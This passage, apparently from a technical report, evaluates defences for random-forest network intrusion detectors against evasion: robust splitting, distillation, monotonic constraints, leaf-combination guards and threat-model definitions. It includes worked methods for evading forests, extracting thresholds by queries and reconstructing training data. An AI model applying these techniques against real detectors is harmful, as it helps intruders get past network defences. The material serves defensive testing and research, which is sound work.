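Most remedies for evasion reduce accuracy or raise more false alarms, so a defender should first measure how easily the forest can be evaded. Zaro found no statistically significant drop in his ordinary forest's detection under SimBA at any budget, so hardening it against SimBA's changes could have improved detection very little. If a test does find evasions, the defender can grow the trees differently or put a guard around the forest. The tester then has to attack the whole system again, with full knowledge of the remedy.

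### Why adversarial training does not carry over

Adversarial training, the standard defence for neural networks, attacks the model while it learns. At every step, PGD changes the training examples to raise the loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Neither part works for a forest, because PGD has no gradient to follow and a tree has no weights to adjust in small steps, since its algorithm sets each threshold only once.

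A defender can instead attack a finished forest, add the evading flows to the training data and grow a new forest. The exact program would supply the strongest examples, but *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that it can take up to an hour for each one. At that rate, one round with 10,000 attack flows would take 417 days. Even at 72 seconds per flow, the slowest average for the forests timed earlier, it would take more than eight days, and the new forest would have new thresholds to attack.

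Faster attacks make retraining more practical, but retraining on their examples may protect only against the kinds of changes those attacks make. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues in which retraining on examples from a fast $L_0$ attack made the model easier to evade under $L_1$ and $L_2$. Retraining on Square Attack examples had a similarly narrow effect on the UNSW-NB15 forest.

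### Choosing a split by its worst case

Robust splitting accounts for the attacker while each tree grows. It scores each candidate threshold by the worst separation the attacker could cause by moving training flows across it, whereas ordinary training uses the separation of the flows as recorded.

Suppose ten flows reach a node. Five are benign, with packet rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five are attacks, with rates of 7, 7, 9, 9 and 10. The attacker can reduce the rate of an attack flow by up to 2 but does not change benign flows. The table gives the weighted Gini impurity $G$ (lower is better) for four thresholds.

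| Threshold on $r$ | Ordinary $G$ | Attack flows that can cross | Worst-case $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.286 | none | 0.286 |
| 4.5 | 0.167 | none | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0 | the two at 7 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.286 | the two at 9 and the one at 10 | 0.500 |

Ordinary training picks a threshold of 6, which separates the classes perfectly. But the attacker can move two of the five attacks below it, where they would join the five benign flows. Robust training picks 4.5, which no attack can cross, but the benign flow at 5 lies on the attack side. No threshold avoids both problems, because an attack slowed from 7 to 5 has the same packet rate as that benign flow.

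Finding the worst case is harder when many flows can cross. With 30 such flows, there are more than a billion ways to divide them between the two sides. For boosted trees, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* checks only four of these: no flow moves, all the movable flows go left, all go right, or all switch sides.

Those four cases can miss the worst one. Suppose four benign flows are safely below a threshold and four attacks are safely above it. One more benign flow and one more attack lie just above the threshold, and this time the attacker can move both. All four cases keep these two flows on the same side and give a $G$ of 0.167, but moving only the attack gives 0.32.

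Chen and colleagues use a greedy rule, which finds the 0.32 by taking the movable flows one at a time and putting each on the side that makes the split worse. They compared the two rules on about 1.26 million candidate splits from four benchmark datasets. The greedy rule found a worse case than the other rule did in 88% to 99.7% of the splits, depending on the dataset, and a milder one in at most 8.6%.

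### TREANT and the attacker's later choices

TREANT, the method of Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, in *Treant*, avoids trying out arrangements. For each threshold, it looks for the two leaf scores, $a$ on the low side and $b$ on the high side, that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{stay low}}\ell(a,y)+\sum_{\text{stay high}}\ell(b,y)+\sum_{\text{can cross}}\max\{\ell(a,y),\,\ell(b,y)\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a flow with label $y$. Each flow that can cross counts on the side where it does more damage. For common losses this sum is convex, so a numerical solver can find the minimum. In the example with ten flows, using squared error with attacks labelled 1 and benign flows 0, the minimum is 1.43 for the threshold of 6 and 0.83 for 4.5. TREANT would therefore also pick 4.5.

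A split that is safe when the algorithm chooses it can become unsafe as the tree grows. Calzavara and colleagues show this with seven training examples with numeric labels. After the first split, the left leaf predicts −1.5 and the right leaf predicts 1.6. The attacker can send one example, whose true value is 0, to either leaf. Its squared error is 2.25 on the left and 2.56 on the right, so the attacker sends it right.

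The algorithm then splits the right side again, which improves this example's prediction there to 1. The attacker now does more damage by leaving the example on the left, so the total loss under attack rises from 3.7 to 3.75, although the split was meant to reduce it. TREANT prevents this by constraining the example's error on the right to at least 2.25. The prediction there becomes 1.5, and the total loss falls to 3. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance and criticise the four-case method for lacking it.

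### Giving each feature its own cost

Training with a single budget for all features defends against changes that no attacker can make. Chen and colleagues instead set separate limits on how far each feature can fall or rise, like the bounds that Pierazzi and colleagues set on an attack. A domain expert rates the attacker's cost of lowering and of raising each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and these ratings determine the limits. TREANT can also express such differences, through rules that each use up a set amount of a shared budget.

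Chen and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees that detect spam links on Twitter, using 25 features and about 296,000 training examples. The attacker knew both the model and the defence, and used the exact program to minimise the total cost of evasion, with weights that matched the limits used in training. The table shows some of the models, with costs calculated from feature values scaled to between 0 and 1.

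| Training | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Cost-aware, smallest limits | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, next larger limits | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, largest limits | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
| Four-case method, same budget of 0.03 for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Four-case method, same budget of 0.1 for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

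The headline result is a 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost, from 0.010 to 0.106. The model with the smallest limits is arguably the better choice, because it achieves a 9.9-fold increase with half as many false alarms. The largest limits made the model less accurate and easier to evade, so defending against larger changes didn't always help. The uniform budget of 0.1 produced the highest evasion cost, but also a false-positive rate of 12%, which few operators could accept.

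The comparison with ordinary training isn't entirely fair because the ordinary model had 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8, while the others had 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24. The models also ran at different false-positive rates.

Chen and colleagues also tested their splitting rule on random forests, but only on general benchmark datasets and with the same budget for every feature. On average, evading these forests required an $L_\infty$ change 3.5 times as large as evading ordinary forests. The factor was 6.4 for handwritten digits, with no loss of accuracy, and 2.1 for genetic sequences, where accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.4%. On a dataset of engine misfires, the factor was 3.9, but the forest rarely predicted a misfire. Its accuracy was 92.3%, barely above the 90.5% that a model could get by never predicting one. The distance to evasion is therefore of little use for judging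 a detector without its detection rate on unmodified traffic.

### Later tests of robust training

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared several of these methods on six datasets, including fraud and malware prediction but no network traffic. They checked the trained models with the exact program. Two kinds of forest gave the best accuracy for their training time, both with and without attack. One used a fast version of the rule from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, and the other used GROOT, a newer splitting rule that finds the best robust split at each node with little extra computation.

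TREANT mostly failed to finish within 48 hours on the three largest datasets, even though Gerlach and colleagues limited these to 10,000 examples. Zaro's training sets were at least eight times as large, so TREANT may be impractical for many intrusion detectors. The models that trained quickly and performed well also tended to take the longest to verify, so a defender has to allow time for testing as well as training.

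Gerlach and colleagues chose each dataset's perturbation budget so that perturbations within it could reverse about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct classifications. On the larger or more complex datasets, forests with deeper trees usually reached 10% with a smaller budget, which suggests that limiting depth may be an easy first remedy.

Robust training may not require modeling attacks. Buijs (2020), in *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, designed splitting rules that restrict the regions a tree labels benign and keep malicious examples out of them. In a white-box test, his best random forests were on average 2.87% more robust and 2.37% more accurate than forests trained with an existing robust method. For single trees, his best approach was 3.17% more accurate but 5.5% less robust. Pashamokhtari and colleagues used a similar idea when they added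 limits to their forest's leaves.

### A hardened forest for botnet traffic

*Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct experiment on network flows. It adapts distillation, a defence from neural networks in which one model learns from another model's scores. A first forest of 894 trees votes on each training flow. If 69% of the trees classify a flow as malicious, its label becomes 0.69 instead of 1. A second forest of 1,352 trees learns to predict these fractions and serves as the detector.

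The data came from CTU-13, a public collection of botnet traffic mixed with normal traffic from a university. Apruzzese and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of six botnet families. To imitate evasion, they increased the duration, packet count, and outgoing and incoming bytes of botnet flows by fixed amounts, alone and in combination, and recalculated the features that depend on them. The increases ranged from 1 to 120 seconds, 1 to 100 packets and 1 to 1,024 bytes. The table shows the share of botnet flows detected, averaged over the six families. For altered flows, the share is also averaged over all the changes.

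| Detector | Original flows | Altered flows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 96.8% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary forest, retrained with some altered flows | 97.0% | 49.9% |
| Distilled forest | 97.5% | 51.5% |

Distillation doubled the forest's detection rate under attack, but the forest still missed almost half of the altered flows. Distillation beat simple retraining by less than two points. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need examples of the attack in advance.

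The defence's effect on average precision on clean traffic depends on how the six families are weighted. The published average rises from 97.7% to 98.0%, but a plain average over the families falls from 99.0% to 98.9%. For the NSIS.ay botnet, precision fell from 99.3% to 97.8%, which means about three times as many false alarms per botnet flow. Average training time rose from 32 to 87 seconds.

This experiment did not test the distilled forest against an attacker who knew its trees. The attacker added the same fixed amounts whatever the detector, and never searched for its thresholds. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had evaded distilled neural networks, but dismiss that threat model as unrealistic because it assumes complete control of the detector. However, such an attack needs only a copy of the model file. The distilled forest still consists of ordinary threshold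 tests, so a tester could run leaf search or the exact program on it without modification.

### Removing features and fixing directions

The simplest defense is to withhold features that attackers can easily change. If the example forest could not use $s$, its score would come from trees A and C alone. The flow with $r=6$ and $w=1$ would score 0.6 and raise an alarm, and the smallest $L_\infty$ change needed to evade detection would grow from 2 to 3. But the score of the benign flow with $r=2$, $s=6$ and $w=1$ would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and set off a false alarm.

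When Apruzzese and colleagues trained on the botnet data without the four features that their attack changes directly, the average F1 on clean traffic fell from 0.973 to 0.873. By the published averages, false alarms per botnet flow rose about sevenfold. They did not test this detector on altered flows. They mention removing only the four base features, but removal protects against a known change only if the defender also removes every feature calculated from them, such as the packet rate.

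A monotonic constraint keeps a feature but fixes the direction of its effect. If attackers can raise a feature but not lower it, the defender requires that the score never fall as the feature rises. Chen and colleagues attribute the idea to Incer and colleagues, who applied it to security classifiers on the assumption that some features are far harder to decrease than to increase. If every tree satisfies the constraint, so does their average. Raising the feature by any amount then cannot lower the forest's score, even if the attacker knows every threshold.

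Tree B in the example forest breaks such a rule, because padding the packets lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.2. With the constraint, the tree could no longer use small packets as a sign of attack. Attackers can also lower their packet rate by waiting, so constraining that feature would mean the defender could no longer treat high rates as more suspicious than low ones.

An attacker can move some flow statistics both up and down. For example, padding raises the mean packet size, and sending extra tiny packets lowers it. To be safe, the score could not depend on that feature at all. Monotonic constraints suit totals that an attacker can only increase, such as the number of forward bytes an attack must send.

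### Watching which leaves a flow reaches

A guard can also check for unusual combinations of leaves without changing the forest. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) observe that most combinations never occur in training. Eight trees trained on a housing dataset had 385,214 possible combinations, far more than the dataset's 20,600 examples. They expected evasions to produce combinations that never occurred in training.

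OC-score, a method by Devos and colleagues, records the leaf that each correctly classified training example reaches in every tree. For a new example, it counts how many leaves differ from those of the closest recorded example with the same predicted label. A high count suggests evasion. Devos and colleagues found that OC-score outperformed four other detectors on boosted trees, random forests and GROOT forests. Their attacks were designed to fool only the tree ensemble, not OC-score.

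In the example forest, suppose the only recorded benign flow has $r=2$, $s=6$ and $w=5$. The easiest evasion, with $r=6$, $s=3$ and $w=1$, reaches the same leaves as the benign flow in trees A and B but a different one in tree C. Its count is 1, so a strict guard would flag it. The flow with $r=5$, $s=3$ and $w=2$ reaches the same leaves as the benign flow in every tree. It has a count of zero and still evades the forest, at a distance of 3 instead of the easiest evasion's 2.

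Every correctly classified benign training flow provides such a combination, and it is easy to calculate the closest point to an attack flow that reaches all of the combination's leaves. To measure the guard, the tester finds the nearest recorded combination that the permitted changes can reach from each attack flow, and compares that distance with the distance needed to evade the forest alone. If the two are nearly equal, the guard adds little protection.

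Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used the idea to detect evasion on networks inside cars in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their system, Maverick, replaces the search through recorded combinations with an autoencoder, which flags combinations unlike those it was trained on. With a random forest of 254 trees, Maverick took 74 microseconds per message, compared with 6,299 for OC-score. The fastest networks they considered allow 112 microseconds per message.

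Both guards identified evasions of this forest almost perfectly. On a second dataset, with XGBoost, Maverick had a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. At the full rate of 8,929 messages per second, that would still produce about nine false alarms every second.

The attacks came from a substitute model trained on separate data, so the attacker knew neither the protected trees nor the autoencoder. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani do not report how many of the modified messages evaded the protected detector without the guard. Their proof that Maverick is equivalent to OC-score assumes that evasions always reach more unusual leaves than normal messages do, so it doesn't cover an attacker who aims for a recorded combination.

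### Random votes and layered filters

Two defences from 2026 are also built around an existing model. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train many classifiers on different subsets of the features and use a random selection of them to classify each case. They tested the defence on synthetic data against an attacker who sees only labels, and measured success by the number of queries the attacker needed.

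A white-box attacker can instead calculate the probability of an alarm. Suppose two of the example forest's three trees are picked at random to judge each flow. The evasion with $r=6$, $s=3$ and $w=1$ sets off an alarm with two of the three possible pairs, and the one with $r=5$, $s=3$ and $w=2$ sets off none. The benign flow with $r=2$, $s=6$ and $w=1$, which the full forest lets through, causes a false alarm a third of the time.

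*SHIELD-IDS* (2026) screens flows with an isolation forest, smooths feature values with a median filter and takes a majority vote among different models. This combination was at least as robust as simpler versions of the same defence. To measure its protection against an informed attacker, a tester would have to search for flows that get past all three steps.

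## Choosing what the attacker is assumed to know

A claim that a forest withstands white-box attacks should mean that no attacker who knows its trees can get an attack flow past it within the permitted changes. Assuming this knowledge is a sensible default for forests, because a model file can leak and searching it for a way to evade detection often takes little computation. However, researchers also use "white-box" in other senses, and some argue that attackers who know this much hardly exist.

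### Three meanings of "white-box"

NIST, the US standards institute, defines the current terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Anything in between is gray-box, and one of NIST's examples is an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

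By that general definition, someone who copies a forest's model file is a gray-box attacker. But NIST's chapter on evasion counts the same person as a white-box attacker, because it requires only full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. The evasion definition is more useful here because the trees determine the score of every flow, so the training data add almost nothing to a search for evasions. The training data matter more when a guard such as OC-score compares flows with recorded training examples, since those records are then part of the system.

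Both definitions describe what the attacker knows, but researchers also call a test "white-box" because they can compute gradients or believe they have found the worst permitted change.

| Meaning | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the parameters | possible if the weights leak | possible if the model file leaks |
| The tester can compute useful gradients | usually | only after smoothing the trees |
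| The tester finds the worst permitted change | rarely, because PGD can miss it | yes, if the exact search finishes |

Running PGD on an ordinary forest satisfies the first meaning but not the other two. An exact search satisfies the first and third without using gradients.

The literature mixes these meanings. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) counts the gradient as part of what a white-box attacker knows, which makes little sense for a forest. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) also includes access that lets the attacker manipulate training, which NIST treats as a capability, separate from knowledge.

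The confusion can affect conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested FGSM, PGD and a close variant of PGD on about 2,200 neural network configurations. The best network had one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU activation. At a budget of 0.5, the attacks succeeded on less than 30% of flows against it, compared with more than half against deeper, adversarially trained networks.

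The paper describes gradient attacks as a "theoretical worst-case adversary", but it also attributes ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, since ReLU's derivative is exactly zero for negative inputs. If that explanation is right, the attacks may have missed evasions, and the network may be less robust than it looks. An ordinary random forest would get a perfect result against FGSM for a similar reason, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

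### Why some results cannot be compared

Let $R$ be the share of attack flows that the detector catches whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Testers rarely know $R$ exactly, but they can bound it:

$$C \le R \le D.$$

Here $C$ is certified detection and $D$ is the share of flows the detector still catches under a particular attack. Every attack gives an upper bound on worst-case detection, because it may miss some evasions, and a lower bound requires a proof.

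Suppose a study reports 40% detection for a neural network under PGD and 95% for a forest under a transfer attack. The forest's true figure could still be 5%, because the transfer attack was built without access to the forest, whereas PGD followed the network's own gradient. The two results come from different attackers, so they are little evidence of which model is more robust. To show that model 1 is more robust than model 2, the tester needs $C_1 > D_2$.

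Zaro's results come close to meeting this standard, because at a budget of 0.5 the forest's certified detection was far higher than either neural network's detection under SimBA. The samples of flows differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap. In the study by Raj and colleagues, the accuracies under attack are upper bounds for both models. Even if the forest's collapse is real, we can't conclude that the neural network is safer, because a better attack might lower the network's accuracy too.

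Results for a single model can also vary widely with the attacker. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested a neural network that detects Windows malware. PGD succeeded in every case and MalGuise, a black-box attack, in 13%. PGD edited feature values directly, while MalGuise had to rewrite programs without breaking them, so the gap doesn't measure how much knowing the model helps an attacker.

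### A fair comparison between model families

A fair comparison uses one attack on all the models and, in addition, the strongest available attack on each.

1. Set every detector to the same false-positive rate, and use the same attack flows, permitted changes and units.
2. Run one query attack on all of them, with the same number of queries per flow. Square Attack, adapted to columns, is a reasonable choice.
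3. Run the strongest available attacks on each model. For tree ensembles, that means an exact search. For neural networks, it means PGD with many restarts, several query attacks and, if the network is small enough, formal verification.
4. Count a flow as detected only if the detector catches it under every attack.

The last step can change the result noticeably. Suppose one attack gets 20 of 100 flows past a detector and another gets 15 past it, with ten flows in both groups. Together, the attacks get 25 flows past the detector, so its detection rate is 75%, compared with 80% and 85% for the attacks separately.

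The common attack shows how the models perform against the same limited attacker. It shouldn't use the gradients of any model being compared, because that model would face a direct attack while the others faced only a transfer attack. Even a query attack can work better on one model family than another, as ZOO's misleading results on XGBoost showed, so the strongest attacks are needed as well.

Those attacks are not equally thorough. An exact search finds every evasion if it finishes, while PGD and query attacks may miss some, which puts forests at a disadvantage in the comparison. The conclusion is therefore firm if the forest has the higher certified detection, but if the network appears to do better, the tester should look harder for evasions before believing it. NIST lists formal verification among the most promising approaches for neural networks but notes that it is computationally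 demanding.

### The case for assuming full knowledge

The usual reason for white-box tests, and the one NIST gives, is to measure a system against the worst-case attacker. Keeping the forest secret is a poor substitute for such a test. If many organisations run the same forest, a leak from one exposes all of them, and the operators may never find out. They can train a new forest, but it will probably have similar weaknesses if the data and features stay the same.

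Assuming a white-box attacker also makes sense if the forest never leaks, because an intruder can evade it without knowing anything about it. For example, an intruder might slow a flood to $r=6$ to spare their own connection, using a tool that happens to send larger packets with $s=3$. This intruder evades the example forest by accident. Certified detection covers this case too, because the proof considers every permitted change, however the attacker arrived at it.

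elShehaby and Matrawy use a similar argument in their 2026 paper. They call white-box access "highly unrealistic" in practice but assume it deliberately, reasoning that a defence that works under harsh conditions will be worth even more under realistic ones. That holds if the tester has found the worst case. It doesn't hold for gradient attacks alone, because a black-box search can succeed where a masked gradient made PGD fail. Li and colleagues found that training against PGD reduced its success rate to as little as 3.2% but gave no protection against MalGuise.

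### The case that outsiders rarely have it

elShehaby and Matrawy's 2023 paper includes an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack down into the conditions it needs. An outsider can't edit the feature vector, seldom knows which features the detector uses, and normally doesn't see its output. An organisation that builds its own detector can keep the model private, and one that buys a detector configures it for its own network. elShehaby and Matrawy see three routes as possibly practical: changing traffic blindly, inferring the detector's reactions through side channels, and training a substitute model on similar data.

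They also question research that assumes the attacker controls the detector's inputs and outputs. They argue that such an attacker has already broken into the system and could use trial and error instead of gradients, so the problem is no longer one of machine learning. This is fair for an attacker who controls the running detector, but a thief who copies the model file once can search it in private and then attack from outside.

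*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Organisations generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave no access. The survey suggests that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access, for instance by allowing too many queries. But the assumptions behind all six types of attack in the survey, including evasion, did apply to some systems. The sample came from personal contacts, social media and online communities, and covered AI in general, so the results don't show how often outsiders have access to an intrusion detector.

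*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) adds an economic argument. A real attacker picks the cheapest method that works and has to get past the whole system, not just the model. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to block bulk attempts such as repeated queries.

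Counting queries doesn't measure the attacker's effort either. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the query count doesn't include the time they spent thinking.

Evidence that attackers avoid gradients can't show that they would ignore a forest's model file if they had one. An attacker who reads the forest's thresholds doesn't compute gradients, and neither does one who pads packets without knowing the model. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 78 of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, from four leading security conferences, considered only deep learning, so the gap they describe between research and practice is mostly about neural networks.

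*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a related point about a detector that does have gradients. An attacker could try random changes and keep the best one at each step. A gradient attack does much the same, but first uses the gradient to narrow the choice. Simple and sophisticated tactics may therefore find the same evasion with different amounts of effort.

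### Evidence from real attacks

The most detailed evidence comes from phishing. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a working detector based on deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 web pages according to their slides, or 4,600 according to NIST. According to the slides, the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. NIST reports that the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both works, so NIST's account is not independent confirmation.

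The sample also contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss a page optimised until the detector confidently accepted it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. But a successful evasion raises no alarm, so its victims may not know to report it. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

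Attackers have used similar low-tech evasion against face recognition. NIST describes more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the identity service ID.me with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a later fraud case, a man used wigs.

For network traffic, NIST lists demonstrations by researchers, none of which led to attacks in the wild. Palo Alto Networks reported evasions of a deep learning detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and its operator. In a demonstration against an email filter, researchers trained a substitute model and used what they learned from it to attack the real filter.

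Although none of these cases shows how intruders evade a forest that classifies flows, they suggest that testers should include simple changes, such as fixed delays and padding, because attackers are likely to try those first. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth having. A white-box test shows how much protection would remain if the attacker learned more.

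### How a forest could become known

**Open-source detectors.** Isidoro Román released aRGus under the MIT licence, so anyone can copy and study the code. If that code includes the forests he translated into C++, anyone can read their splits. He assumes that an attacker can't imitate benign traffic on all features at once, and doesn't mention an attacker who reads the trees. Such an attacker wouldn't have to imitate benign traffic. The flow with $r=6$, $s=3$ and $w=1$ evades the example forest even though it is quite different from the benign flow with $r=2$, $s=6$ and $w=5$.

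**Shared and purchased models.** If a vendor ships the same forest to every customer, an attacker can get it by becoming a customer. The attacker may still not know the alarm threshold, which gives operators who set it locally some protection. The easiest evasion of the example forest has a score of 0.467 and fails if the operator has lowered the threshold to 0.4. The attacker can instead aim for the lowest possible score, which requires an $L_\infty$ change of 3 rather than 2, so hiding the threshold makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

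An employee, a contractor or an intruder with access to a backup can copy a forest of a few megabytes in seconds. Foundjem and colleagues include models and their parameters among the assets that attackers may steal. The copy becomes less useful to the attacker as the operator retrains the forest. elShehaby and Matrawy report that continuous retraining can weaken gradient attacks even when the training data contains no adversarial examples. In a forest, retraining may move a threshold from 6 to 5.9. That would defeat an attack that lowered the feature to exactly 6, but not one that left a margin by lowering it to 5.5.

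**Extraction by queries.** In NIST's terminology, model extraction means obtaining information about a model, for example by querying it. An attacker who sees the example forest's scores and knows where to look needs roughly 50 queries to find its thresholds and all its scores. With $s=2$ and $w=1$, lowering $r$ reduces the score from 0.867 to 0.667 at the threshold of 6 and to 0.6 at the threshold of 5. Halving the search interval ten times locates a threshold to within 0.01, so the four thresholds take about 40 queries. One query in each of the 12 cells then gives all the scores.

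An attacker's copy of the forest doesn't have to contain the same trees. Suppose trees A and B have two leaves each. Adding 0.1 to both of A's leaf scores and subtracting 0.1 from both of B's doesn't change any forest score, so queries can't distinguish the two versions. An attacker planning an evasion can use either version because both raise the same alarms.

An attacker who sees only alarms learns nothing by lowering $r$ with $s=2$ and $w=1$, because the forest raises an alarm at every rate. The attacker has to try other combinations, such as $s=6$ and $w=1$, where the alarm stops at $r=6$.

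Copying a realistic forest exactly is much harder. If each of 200 trees had 1,000 tests, finding all 200,000 thresholds at ten queries each would take two million queries. Tests deep in a tree are also harder to find because they affect only the flows that reach them. An approximate copy takes fewer queries but can be wrong about which flows evade detection. If it puts tree A's threshold at 6.2, the flow with $r=6.2$ and $s=3$ evades the copy but sets off the real alarm. A margin helps here too, because a rate of 5.8 would evade both.

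**Training on the same public data.** A forest's random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, so anyone with the same data, settings, software version and seed can reproduce the trees exactly. An operator who deploys a forest from a published script should treat the forest as public. If only the seed is secret, the attacker's trees will differ from the operator's, but many thresholds will fall between the same neighbouring values in the data. To measure how much protection a secret seed gives, the tester can train ten forests with different seeds, compute evasions on nine and try them on the tenth.

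### What a forest reveals about its training data

A disclosed forest can also expose the traffic it was trained on. NIST distinguishes several such privacy attacks. Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records, membership inference determines whether a particular record was among them, and property inference reveals characteristics of the training data as a whole.

Forests are vulnerable to data reconstruction because every leaf of an ordinary tree contains at least one training flow. The tests on the path to a leaf therefore describe where that flow lies. Suppose a path requires a destination port above 8442.5 and at most 8443.5. Ports are whole numbers, so some training flow must have gone to port 8443. If the leaf's score is zero, that flow was benign, and the organisation may run an internal service on that port.

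Thresholds can reveal values too. When the training software places a threshold $t$ halfway between two neighbouring values $a$ and $b$, then

$$b = 2t - a.$$

A reader who knows that one packet size was 60 bytes and sees a threshold of 480 can work out that the next size at that node was 900 bytes. Model files may also store how many training flows reached each node, which TreeSHAP requires, and these counts reveal the class proportions. A known flow that lands in unusually small leaves in most of the trees may well have been in the training data.

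The privacy risk of disclosing a forest depends on where its training data came from. aRGus uses synthetic training data, so its trees reveal little about any hospital's traffic. Isidoro Román plans to retrain on real flows and combine data from several installations, which would make disclosure riskier. Removing addresses, ports and timestamps before training reduces the risk. Requiring a minimum number of flows per leaf also helps, though it doesn't guarantee privacy.

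### Matching the test to the situation

Every evaluation of a forest should include a white-box search, because the search's result doesn't depend on a guess about who might obtain the model. Tests with weaker attackers help an operator estimate what is likely to happen on a particular network. The table uses NIST's definition of white-box for evasion attacks. Several rows may apply to the same detector.

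| Situation | Attacker to assume | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download or buy the detector | white-box, perhaps without the local alarm threshold | exact search at the local threshold, and a search for the lowest reachable score |
| An insider or intruder could copy the model file | white-box | exact search |
| The data, script and seed are public | white-box | exact search |
| The data and features are public but the seed is secret | gray-box | evasions computed on forests with other seeds |
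| A private detector blocks traffic, so outsiders can see its decisions | black-box with label queries | label-only attack with few queries, counting the alarms it causes |
| A private detector reports only to its operator | black-box without queries | fixed delays and padding, chosen without looking at the detector |
| The operator has added a defence | white-box, including knowledge of the defence | attack on the whole system |
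| A study compares model families | the same knowledge of every model | one common attack, plus the strongest available for each |
| The operator wants to share a forest trained on private traffic | someone with the model but not the data | check for leaves with very few flows and for features that identify machines |

A published result should state:

- which parts of the system the attacker knows, including the trees, feature calculations, alarm threshold, defences and training data
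- which features the attacker can change, by how much, and in what units
- whether the attacker can send queries, how many, and whether they see scores or only alarms
- the false-positive rate and the detection rate on unmodified attacks
- the settings of every attack, and whether its gradients were zero
- the numbers of evasions found, flows certified as safe and flows left undecided
- whether the tester changed feature values or real packets, and whether the modified attack still worked
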